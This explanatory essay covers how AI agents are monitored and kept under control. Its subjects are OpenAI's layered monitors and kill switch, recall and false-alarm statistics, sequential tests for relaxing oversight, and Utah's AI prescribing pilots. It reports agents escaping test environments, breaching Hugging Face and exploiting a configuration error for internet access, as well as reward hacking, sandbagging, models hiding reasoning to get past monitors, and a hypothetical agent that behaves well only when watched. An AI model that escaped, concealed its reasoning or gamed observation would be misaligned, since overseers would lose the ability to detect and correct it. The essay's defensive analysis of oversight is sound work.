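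Finding harms that nobody has listed requires a different kind of search, and OpenAI describes one that starts from users' reactions. When a model fails to help people, their responses often show it, sometimes without their realising that anything went wrong, and a second model can look for those signs across many conversations. This might have exposed the unreliable advice from overly warm models before anyone thought to test for it. It is less likely to work when the person harmed is outside the conversation, or when the user is pleased with a bad answer.

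### OpenAI's layers

Checking everything closely takes too many resources, so developers use lightweight checks to decide where to apply more intensive ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that run before people respond: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

The probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI runs them on every token that a monitored model produces. They pass possible problems to a series of systems that use increasing amounts of computing power. These systems examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

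The later layers need the full sequence of actions because a reviewer who approves them one at a time can miss their combined effect. OpenAI found in an earlier internal deployment that every action could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. It paused that deployment and rebuilt its safeguards to follow whole sequences of actions.

| Part of the system | Coverage | Recall | Speed |
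|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Every token of monitored work | Sets the ceiling, because later layers see only what the probes pass on | While the model is writing |
| Automated investigators | Only what earlier layers flag | May lose some real cases, but remove many false alarms | OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign |
| Staff | The most serious alerts | Depends on their judgment and workload | 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, or they are expected to pause the work |
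| Stopping system | All frontier research work | Adds none | Up to 35 seconds after the instruction |

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, though this varies widely between types of work. A hypothetical example shows how monitoring in layers can keep the figure that low. Suppose the probes add 2% to the computing needed to run a model and flag 2% of its activity, and that investigating an action takes nine times as much computing as the action itself. Investigating only the flagged activity brings the total to 2% + 9 × 2%, or 20%. Investigating everything would add 900%.

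Layers also reduce the number of alerts that reach people. If the probes flag 20,000 of a million actions, including 720 of the 800 harmful ones, staff are unlikely to want to read them all. If the investigators then pass on 90% of the flagged harmful actions and 1% of the flagged harmless ones, staff will receive about 840 alerts, of which 77% are real. However, each layer misses some harmful actions. The probes and the investigators each catch 90% of the harmful actions they check, so together they catch only 81%.

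If a company spends $10m a quarter running its agents, 20% of that is $2m, which is what the engineers cost in the payments example. But monitors that only raise alerts prevent much less harm than engineers who can block a change, so the break-even probability will be higher unless someone can stop the agent quickly.

### Coverage on paper

A coverage percentage should state what total it is measured against, as OpenAI's earlier figures show. AINews reports that the GPT-5.4 system reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents and that less than 0.1% of agent activity was outside its coverage. Yet the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 had no such monitoring. Both can be true if the 0.1% refers only to internal coding agents. A board member who saw that figure in the spring could easily have concluded that OpenAI monitored almost everything.

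By November, OpenAI had widened its monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, and all activity by frontier research models.

In September, the wider monitoring detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This detection is better evidence that the monitors work than their success on a replay of the July breach, because OpenAI presumably had not adjusted them to this case beforehand. It still doesn't give a recall figure, because the number of similar cases the monitors missed is unknown.

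Wider coverage also makes counts from different periods hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments. That count alone can't establish whether agents were escaping more often than before, because OpenAI had been looking in more places.

Outside evaluators have begun to separate these questions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes testing whether monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and whether the developer can trust the monitors themselves, which are often its own internal models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its safeguards from inside the company. They could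 improve the estimate of recall considerably by writing planted cases that the monitoring team hasn't seen.

OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. Those audits could serve as the random sample, provided the auditors choose what to read without looking at the monitors' flags.

### Stopping an agent in time

Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision to pause another 30. At their average pace on 19 July, agents would still have read about 170 of OpenAI's stored secrets in that hour.

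In November OpenAI announced two changes that shorten the delay. If a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI now automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff. The pause goes through a central system that OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as connected to every research workload that runs a model. This system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. The monitor sends Control Room the job's ID number. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to remove.

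If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. A fault in this one service can halt all of the company's frontier research, which gives engineers a strong reason to keep it running.

Blocking a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a program that the model has already started, or recover data that it has already sent. Stopping the model quickly also can't make up for poor recall, because the stop begins only after an alarm.

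### Models that are harder to monitor

Much of this monitoring depends on models writing out their reasoning in a form a reviewer can follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Newer models may also reveal less of their reasoning.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports three kinds of evidence that frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

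The last result matters most for a developer that hopes to monitor a model without its written reasoning, since the obvious substitute is monitoring its actions. The researchers instructed the models to escape, so the experiment measures what models can do when told to, not how often they would try to escape in ordinary use. A developer setting oversight can therefore use it as evidence about the monitor's recall, but not about the rate of harm.

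In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied one source of the change. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If that continues, developers will lose some visibility into models' reasoning as a by-product of making better models. A recall figure measured on one generation of models would then tend to be too high for the next.

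A developer's own choices can speed this up. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) discusses a report in The Information that OpenAI was exploring a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking, and argues that the technique could make such monitoring difficult or impossible. Training that rewards a model for not setting off the monitor can also do damage, because the model may learn to hide a problem instead of avoiding it. OpenAI treats avoiding that incentive as part of designing its monitoring.

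Probes may fill part of the gap because they don't need written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). It also describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens, using little compute. But a probe for one kind of misbehaviour may not detect another, and AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

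If a company monitors all of an agent's actions and then replaces the model, a fall in the monitor's recall could mislead anyone estimating risk, because it looks exactly like an improvement in safety.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per month | 800 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 75% | 45% |
| Harmful actions found | 600 | 450 |

The company detects a quarter fewer incidents, even though the number of harmful actions has risen by a quarter. If it keeps dividing the number of detected incidents by the old recall of 75%, it will estimate 600 harmful actions when there were 1,000.

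The company can avoid this mistake by measuring recall again for each new model, using test cases in which the new model does the work. Transcripts from the old model aren't a substitute, because its reasoning may be easier to follow. The company can also run the monitor twice on the same cases, once with the model's reasoning and once without. If recall falls from 75% to 45% without the reasoning, the company knows roughly how much recall it could lose if future models stop writing their reasoning down.

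OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three ways the company measures how well its models behave: fixed tests, audits that search for hidden problems, and monitoring during training and internal use. Recall therefore matters to OpenAI's claims about safety as well as to its security. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants the first safety check shared by all leading developers to cover how well people can monitor a model. It has not specified what level a model must reach or how a developer would demonstrate it.

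### Tired reviewers

People can read only a small part of what agents produce. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe the evidence in Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face breach: about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. The investigators used AI to read most of it and spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. They were still unsure whether their AI reviewers had accurately reported what the agents did.

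AI reviewers also create work for people. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, although it still missed subtle cases. Auditors detected deliberate underperformance 71% to 81% of the time, but these were all cases that researchers had made up. There were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a person needs 15 minutes to resolve each alarm, all 5,000 would take 1,250 hours, including 750 spent on false alarms.

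The ratio of false alarms to real ones would be worse in most real work because harm is rarer there. If 800 of a million actions in a month are harmful, an auditor that catches 98% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise 784 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who find that 13 in 14 alarms are false will start to dismiss them quickly, and more harmful actions will be missed even though no one has changed the system.

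Random review is tedious because almost nothing in the sample is harmful. Psychologists who study baggage screening have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. This is a good reason to plant known harmful cases in the ordinary queue rather than in a separate test, where reviewers expect to find harm and pay closer attention. Planting them throughout a shift also lets a company compare recall at its start and end. If recall drops from 80% to 50%, shorter shifts may help more than extra staff.

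A company with limited hours also has to choose between checking many actions quickly and a few closely. In 170 hours, reviewers can spend one minute on each of 10,000 actions or ten minutes on each of 1,000. Suppose the quick check catches 30% of harmful actions and the slow one 90%. If 800 actions per million are harmful, the quick check will find 2.4 on average and the slow one 0.7. The quick check gives a narrower interval for the rate of harmful actions, but only if the company has a good estimate of that 30%. An error of ten percentage points in recall changes the estimated rate far more at 30% than at 90%. A sensible compromise is to check most of the sample quickly and recheck a small random part of it slowly, which also tests the quick check's recall on real actions.

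### Privacy

Random review is harder to justify to users than targeted review, because a detector's flag gives the company some reason to read a conversation. In a random sample of 10,000 actions with 8 harmful ones, the other 9,992 may expose the affairs of people whose agent did nothing wrong. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what their purpose needs, so a company should be able to explain why it needs 10,000 records and not 1,000. It can explain that a smaller sample widens the interval around the estimate. With 1,000 records, reviewers would probably find one harmful action or none, and the estimate would be almost useless.

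The company can remove names and account numbers before anyone reads the sample, but removing too much may hide the harm. A reviewer can't see that the refund agent gave one customer another's address if both addresses are blacked out. The company can also have an automated reviewer read everything and show people only the cases it can't settle, but this relies more on a reviewer whose recall is uncertain.

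Letting customers opt out of review respects their wishes but can bias the estimate of risk. Suppose the customers who opt out account for 20% of the agent's actions, and harm is five times as common in their work, perhaps because it involves more sensitive records. If 0.08% of the reviewed actions are harmful, applying that rate to all customers gives an estimate of 800 harmful actions in a million. The true total is 1,440, with 640 among the reviewed actions and 800 among the rest. A larger sample of the reviewed customers' work wouldn't correct the estimate because it would still leave out the customers who opted out, just as the refund agent's tests left out some languages.

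Some activity can't be monitored for technical reasons. AINews attributes most of the gap in OpenAI's spring coverage to custom or local deployments. Even 0.1% of tens of millions of sessions is still tens of thousands of sessions, and unusual set-ups may also carry unusual risks. A company that can't monitor these set-ups can exclude them from its risk estimate and say so, or restrict what agents may do in them until it can monitor them.

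## Tightening and relaxing oversight as evidence arrives

Each month of random review adds to a system's record, and the company eventually has to decide whether that record justifies less checking or more. A manager who decides month by month will probably relax oversight after a period without incidents and tighten it after an embarrassing one. A sequential rule removes some of that temptation because the company sets in advance how it will decide, after each new observation, whether to tighten, relax or maintain oversight.

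### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the best-known rule of this kind in the 1940s, for factories that wanted to stop inspecting as soon as they had seen enough. It is called the sequential probability ratio test. The shop with the refund agent could apply it like this:

1. Choose two rates. The shop would be content if 0.1% of the agent's actions broke its rules, and would not tolerate 0.5%.
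2. Choose two error rates. The shop accepts a 5% chance of tightening when the true rate is 0.1%, and a 5% chance of relaxing when it is 0.5%.
3. Start a running ratio at 1. The ratio measures how much better the record fits a rate of 0.5% than a rate of 0.1%.
4. Update the ratio after each randomly chosen review. A violation is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. A clean review is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.
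5. Tighten if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Relax if it falls to 0.05/0.95, which is 1/19. Anywhere in between, keep the present level and go on reviewing.

If every review is clean, the number needed to relax is:

*n* = ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.995) = 2.944/0.00401 ≈ 734

At a minute each, 734 clean reviews take about 12 hours. One violation offsets about 401 clean reviews, so an organization that finds one needs about 1,136 clean reviews in total.

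Two violations at the start raise the ratio to 25, and it stays above 19 as long as there are no more than 68 clean reviews. After 400 clean reviews, the same two violations would bring the ratio only to about 5, so the shop would carry on as before.

| Violations so far | Tighten if clean reviews number at most | Relax once clean reviews reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 734 |
| 1 | – | 1,136 |
| 2 | 68 | 1,537 |
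| 3 | 469 | 1,938 |
| 4 | 870 | 2,339 |

A reviewer can keep this table on the wall and never touch a logarithm.

Wald's test saves reviews by stopping early when the answer is clear. It takes about 1,150 reviews on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 800 if it is 0.5%. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 1,830, and the shop would relax if it found four violations or fewer. In Wald's test, a violation usually carries the ratio well past 19, so the real chance of wrongly tightening is nearer 3% than the 5% the shop set.

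If the agent's true rate lies between the two, the shop may have to wait much longer, so it is sensible to set a maximum, perhaps 3,000 reviews, after which the shop keeps the present level of oversight. The shop also has to allow for violations its reviewers miss. If they catch only 75%, it needs 979 clean reviews instead of 734.

The probability that the agent is good depends on what the shop believed before the reviews as well as on the ratio of 1/19, so it is not necessarily 95%. If the shop began by thinking the 0.5% rate nine times as likely as the 0.1% rate, then after 734 clean reviews it should think the lower rate only about twice as likely as the higher one. A company with strong reasons for suspicion should require a longer record.

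### When one mistake costs more than the other

The two error rates don't have to be equal. Wrongly relaxing oversight cost the payments company about nine times as much as wrongly keeping it strict, so a company in that position should accept a much smaller chance of wrongly relaxing than of wrongly tightening.

If *β* is the chance of wrongly relaxing and *α* the chance of wrongly tightening, the shop relaxes when the ratio falls to *β*/(1 − *α*) and tightens when it reaches (1 − *β*)/*α*. With the same two violation rates as before, the limits move like this:

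| Chance of wrongly relaxing | Chance of wrongly tightening | Clean reviews needed to relax | Early violations that tighten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 734 | Two, with at most 68 clean reviews |
| 1% | 5% | 1,136 | Two, with at most 58 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,122 | Two, with at most 230 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1,709 | Two, with at most 55 |
| 5% | 1% | 745 | Three, with at most 68 |

Each limit depends mostly on one of the errors. Cutting the chance of wrongly relaxing oversight from 5% to 1% adds about 400 clean reviews to the number needed before relaxing, but hardly changes how fast oversight tightens. The third row suits the payments company best because oversight relaxes slowly and tightens fairly easily, though some of the tightening will be unnecessary.

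### Why repeated checks mislead

Many companies would instead run an ordinary statistical test every month. Such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if a company runs it only once, on a sample whose size it chose beforehand. Testing a growing record five times raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and testing it ten times raises the chance to about 19%. (Five separate samples would give 23%, but here each test includes all the earlier data.) A company that keeps testing forever is certain to get a false alarm.

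Repeatedly checking the evidence can produce false reassurance as well as false alarms, and false reassurance is the greater danger for an overseer. A manager who wants to cut the review budget can check the upper bound on risk after every batch and relax oversight the first time it looks low enough.

Wald's ratio doesn't have this flaw, and a betting game explains why. Imagine a player who starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the agent's violation rate is 0.1%. A violation multiplies the player's money by 5, and a clean review multiplies it by 0.995/0.999. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is:

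0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1

So the game is fair, which means a player who can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone checks the score. If the money reaches €20, the shop has good grounds to reject the claim, even though it checked every day.

Statisticians call methods with this property "always valid". One of them, the confidence sequence, gives a range for the violation rate after every review, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. In effect, the player bets against every possible rate at once, and the range consists of the rates against which the player hasn't yet turned the starting stake into 20 times as much. The shop doesn't need to pick an acceptable and an unacceptable rate first, and it can relax oversight on any day when the whole range is below its target.

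Letting managers look at the results whenever they like requires some extra reviews. Suppose the player puts half the stake on the agent never failing and spreads the other half over other rates. After 300 clean reviews, the upper end of the range is about 1.2%, compared with 1% under the rule of three. The shop needs about 370 clean reviews to bring it down to 1%. That seems worthwhile, since managers will look whenever they like anyway.

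### Switching rules from factory inspection

A company that finds even this too elaborate can borrow from ISO 2859-1, an international standard for buyers who inspect goods in batches. An inspector takes a sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the batch on the result. The supplier's recent record then decides how severe the next inspection will be. These are the rules in the 1999 edition:

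| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches within any five in a row, or fewer |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | The supplier's score reaches 30, production is steady, and the authority in charge agrees |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one batch, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to a halt | Rejections under tightened inspection add up to five |

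Under the strictest sampling plans, which allow at most one defect in a sample, each accepted batch adds two points to the score and a rejection resets it to zero. Other plans add three points, but only if the batch would also have met the next stricter standard. A supplier therefore needs 10 to 15 good batches in a row to reach reduced inspection, but can lose it after one bad batch.

When inspection halts, the buyer stops accepting batches based on samples until the supplier has improved its process, then resumes at the tightened level. Wald's test has no such step, because it ends once the shop has decided to tighten. For an AI agent, the natural equivalent is to switch the agent off until its developer has explained and fixed the cause of the halt.

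The shop could treat every 100 reviews as a batch and reject any batch with a violation. An agent with a 0.1% violation rate would then have about a 7% chance of moving to tightened review within its first five batches, and one with a 0.5% rate would have a 65% chance. Under tightened review, the better agent would have a 61% chance of leaving after the first five batches, compared with 8% for the worse one. An agent would need 15 clean batches, or 1,500 reviews, to qualify for reduced review, about twice as many as Wald's test required. Even the better agent would have only a 22% chance of doing that on its first attempt.

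The rules waste information, since a batch with four violations counts the same as a batch with one, and the shop can't directly choose its error rates. But a clerk can apply them, and they cover when to tighten oversight, when to relax it, and when to give up. A company that would never maintain a running ratio is better off with these rules than with a manager's impressions.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

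Utah has built a staged scheme like this for medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules so a company can test an AI service. The office's agreements with Nolla Health and Doctronic let AI issue or renew prescriptions.

Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and basic health information, then check in weekly. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the service is for adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin, and doesn't cover severe acne.

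In the first stage, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews the decisions daily. In the third, physicians check a sample each week. Some accounts end the second stage at the 500th patient, but KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, it covers roughly the next 500, which would take it to about the 600th.

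Nolla relaxes its oversight in a sensible order. The second stage changes only the timing of review. Physicians still review every decision, so they keep learning at the full rate, and they see how the AI performs without prior approval. The share of decisions they review falls only in the third stage, and the limits on what the AI may prescribe stay in place throughout.

By the rule of three, 100 clean records put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%, 500 put it at about 0.6%, and 600 put it at 0.5%. If the state's acceptable and unacceptable rates were 0.1% and 0.5%, as in the shop's example, 100 clean records would favour the lower rate by only 1.5 to one and 500 by about seven to one, both below Wald's limit of 19 to one.

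Physicians may also disagree with some of the first 100 recommendations. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If physicians disagree with 4%, the chance that they approve all of the first 100 is about 2%. Four disagreements in 100 would give an upper bound of about 9% on the disagreement rate. Most disagreements about acne cream are probably harmless, so the state needs to decide, before it sees any, how to separate the ones that matter from differences of taste.

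### The earlier renewal pilot

The state's agreement with Doctronic is older and covers more serious medicines, but only renewals. Its AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including blood thinners and antidepressants, but not controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the company's plan for review.

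| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Until about the 500th or 600th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later review | A weekly sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Upper bound if the first stage is clean | 3% | 1.2% |
| Upper bound if the first two stages are clean | 0.6% or 0.5% | 0.24% |

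Later descriptions of the Doctronic pilot are stricter than this plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes, so 250 patients spread evenly would leave about 28 in each. Even if physicians found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for any one class would be about 10%, and good results with blood pressure medicines could move blood thinners to the next stage too. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in every class would lower that bound to 1.2%, but would take up to 2,250 reviews.

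Doctronic has moved slowly. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic reported to the state that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September.

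According to Nonalgorithmic, the company's own figures show 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. At that rate, physicians would disagree with the AI in about one case in 33. While physicians approve each renewal, the only loss from a disagreement is time. Once they review only a sample, most of the renewals they would have refused will reach the pharmacy.

That later sample may be small. At the pace of the first nine months, Doctronic would receive about 257 requests a month, so reviewing 5% to 10% of them would mean reading 13 to 26. If an update made the AI wrong in 5% of cases, a month's sample would have a 49% to 74% chance of containing at least one error.

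The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* rightly tells applicants to outline benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a protocol for going back a phase if performance falls. Doctronic's plan gives exact patient numbers and lists what the company will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't give the scores the company must reach. This leaves the state to decide whether a result such as 97% is good enough after seeing it.

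### Harms too rare or too severe to count

No scheme based on counting can reveal much about rare disasters. If one patient in 5,000 would have a dangerous reaction that a physician would have foreseen, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. For a harm that the shop would accept at one in 100,000 actions but not at five in 100,000, Wald's test requires about 73,600 clean reviews before the shop can relax oversight, and at least two disasters before it tightens oversight.

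Counting also reveals little about people who set out to abuse a system. An outside red team found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's service under hostile use. The state concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That may well be right, but a thousand typical users would not have exposed those weaknesses.

The best remedy is to count a more common event that precedes the disaster. For the refund agent, this could be any attempt to open records it has no permission to see. If one attempt in 50 leads to a disaster, then disaster rates of one and five in 100,000 actions correspond to attempts in one action in 2,000 and one in 400. The shop can tell those two attempt rates apart with about 1,470 clean reviews. However, the one in 50 is a guess, and a more capable agent may succeed more often.

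For the most severe harms, the shop should tighten oversight after one serious near miss, without waiting for a ratio. Some access limits should stay on however good the record is, because the record doesn't cover what they restrict. For example, ten thousand correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are no reason to let an AI renew opioids.

### Systems that change

Wald's test assumes a constant violation rate, but an AI system's rate may change. If the shop kept updating the ratio through 3,000 clean reviews, the ratio would fall to about one in 170,000. After that clean record, an agent that got worse would have to commit at least ten violations before the ratio rose back to 19.

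The statistician E. S. Page published a fix in 1954, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Here, that means the shop resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Good behaviour then builds up no credit against later violations, and two violations with at most 68 clean reviews between them always trigger tightening. An agent whose violation rate stays at 0.1% sets off a false alarm about once every 10,700 reviews. If the rate rises to 0.5%, an alarm comes after about 620 reviews on average.

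At 100 reviews a week, 620 reviews take about six weeks, which is acceptable for a change that nobody knew about. After every material change it knows about, the company should return to its starting level of oversight and reset the ratio to 1, without waiting for violations to appear. Material changes include a new version of the model, new instructions or tools, wider access, and a new group of users.

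Utah's agreements only partly provide for resetting oversight after an AI system is updated. Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into its AI's training and regularly update the AI's safety parameters, but its phases depend on the number of patients since the pilot began, and an update does not return it to the first phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires every party's signature before Nolla can change its proposal. This lets the state insist on a reset when the proposal changes, but a company could perhaps replace the model without changing the proposal.

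Full resets require a lot of reviewing when a system changes often. An organization that does 500 reviews a month and gets a new version every month will never reach 734 reviews of any one version. It can ask the developer to group small updates. It can also run the new version on cases that reviewers have already judged and have them read only those where the two versions differ. If the versions agree on 980 of 1,000 old cases, reviewers have only 20 to read, and the new version might reasonably start at an intermediate level instead of the strictest. Old cases don't show what the new version will do with a new ability, so an update that adds one still needs the full reset.

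### Good behaviour under observation

An agent might also behave well only when it expects someone to check. If it breaks the rules in 0.01% of the actions it expects reviewers to read and in 1% of the others, it has a 93% chance of producing 734 clean reviews in a row. The shop would then relax its oversight, and more of the agent's actions would go unwatched.

The shop can make this harder by waiting until the agent has acted to choose what to review, and by leaving no sign of the choice. For example, if refunds that need approval take an hour and the rest go through at once, the agent can tell them apart, so the shop might add the same delay to some refunds that don't need approval.

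The shop can also test for the problem directly by secretly continuing to read every action for the first few weeks after it relaxes oversight, and running a fresh test on that period alone. At a violation rate of 1%, reviewers with good recall would find about one violation per 100 actions, and the ratio would soon reach 19. Nolla's second stage does roughly this, without the secrecy. If an agent could tell that it was still being supervised during this period, no amount of review could show how it behaves unsupervised, and the shop would have to rely on access limits.

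### Pressure to relax on schedule

A stage that ends at the 100th patient works like a schedule, and a company can end it sooner by signing up patients faster. Nolla has a reason to reach the third stage quickly because its pilot lasts a year. Anyone who keeps it in the first stage because of a few doubtful cases will have to explain why.

The dispute over Doctronic shows how people can read too much into a good record under strict oversight. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state declined, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and noting that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. That is a fair answer to the board's recommendation, but it isn't a reason to move to the next phase, because the safety record reflects the combined work of the AI and the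 physicians.

It would help if the state set pass marks in writing before the first patient. It might accept serious errors in 1% of Nolla's prescriptions but not in 3%. With a 5% chance each of a wrong pass and a wrong failure, Wald's test would end the first stage after 145 clean approvals instead of 100, and each serious error would add 54 to that number. Three serious errors in the first 20 patients would be enough to pause the pilot. A physician whom the company doesn't pay could reread some of the cases, since a reviewer who wants the pilot to advance can record a serious error as a minor one.

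Oversight should tighten automatically but relax only by a deliberate decision. The state could also let each lighter level expire after six months, so that stricter review returns unless someone renews the lighter level on fresh evidence. However, busy or nervous officials may never renew it. The recombinant DNA rules stayed unchanged for two and a half years after the evidence no longer supported them. It therefore makes sense to fix the date on which overseers must review the record, without deciding the outcome in advance.

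## Who decides, and who has to prove what

The evidence will often be ambiguous at the review date, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Ambiguous evidence keeps oversight strict if the developer must show that its system is safe, but leaves oversight light if the regulator must show that the system is dangerous.

### One result under two rules

Suppose a regulator adopts the payments company's break-even probability, 0.5% a quarter, as the limit for light oversight. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a quarter and each harmful change has a 0.5% chance of causing the major loss, the limit is one harmful change in 2,000. Testers give 3,000 changes to reviewers who spot 80% of the harmful ones. If the agent is exactly at the limit, the reviewers would find 1.2 harmful changes on average.

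Whoever has the burden of proof must make their case with 95% confidence. The regulator can show that the agent exceeds the limit with four findings, because an agent at the limit would produce four or more only about 3% of the time. Three findings aren't enough, since it would produce three or more 12% of the time. The developer can't show that the agent is within the limit with 3,000 changes, because even if the reviewers find nothing, the rule of three, corrected for recall, gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful changes that is 2.5 times the limit.

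| Harmful changes found in 3,000 | Developer must show safety | Regulator must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Strict oversight | Light oversight |
| 4 or more | Strict oversight | Strict oversight |

An agent twice as dangerous as the limit allows would produce three findings or fewer 78% of the time, so the regulator would usually fail to prove the case against it. The developer also has a heavy burden, because it needs 7,500 changes without a finding, and an agent five times safer than the limit has only a 55% chance of achieving that on the first attempt.

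The amount of proof required can also vary. In the earlier example of a $100bn loss, a short pause was worthwhile once the probability of the loss reached 1%, and a year-long stop by every developer once it reached 67%. On those figures, the usual civil court standard of "more likely than not" (above 50%) is a little lenient for the long stop and about fifty times too demanding for the pause.

### Where current rules put the burden

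Under California's SB 53, neither the developer nor the state has to prove much before a release. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law has applied since January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1m per violation.

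A developer doesn't have to persuade California that a model is safe, and the state can't block a model on the grounds that the evidence is ambiguous. The state can penalise a developer for breaking the developer's own framework. A breach is easier to prove if the developer promised not to release a model above a certain test score than if it promised "appropriate" safeguards, so developers have some reason to write vague frameworks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

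New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this provision.

Both deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A developer that monitors less will also find fewer incidents to report.

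The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 puts the burden of proof on the government. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that it would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have to prove such a risk in court before it could block a model. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording.

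That test is hard to meet when the ability is unknown. OpenAI needed 25 days, its own experts and full access to Astra to establish that the model had Critical hacking ability, and a government lawyer might have to establish the same thing from outside the company. A model can also have a dangerous ability for months before anyone tries to misuse it, and until then the government may have no imminent harm to show.

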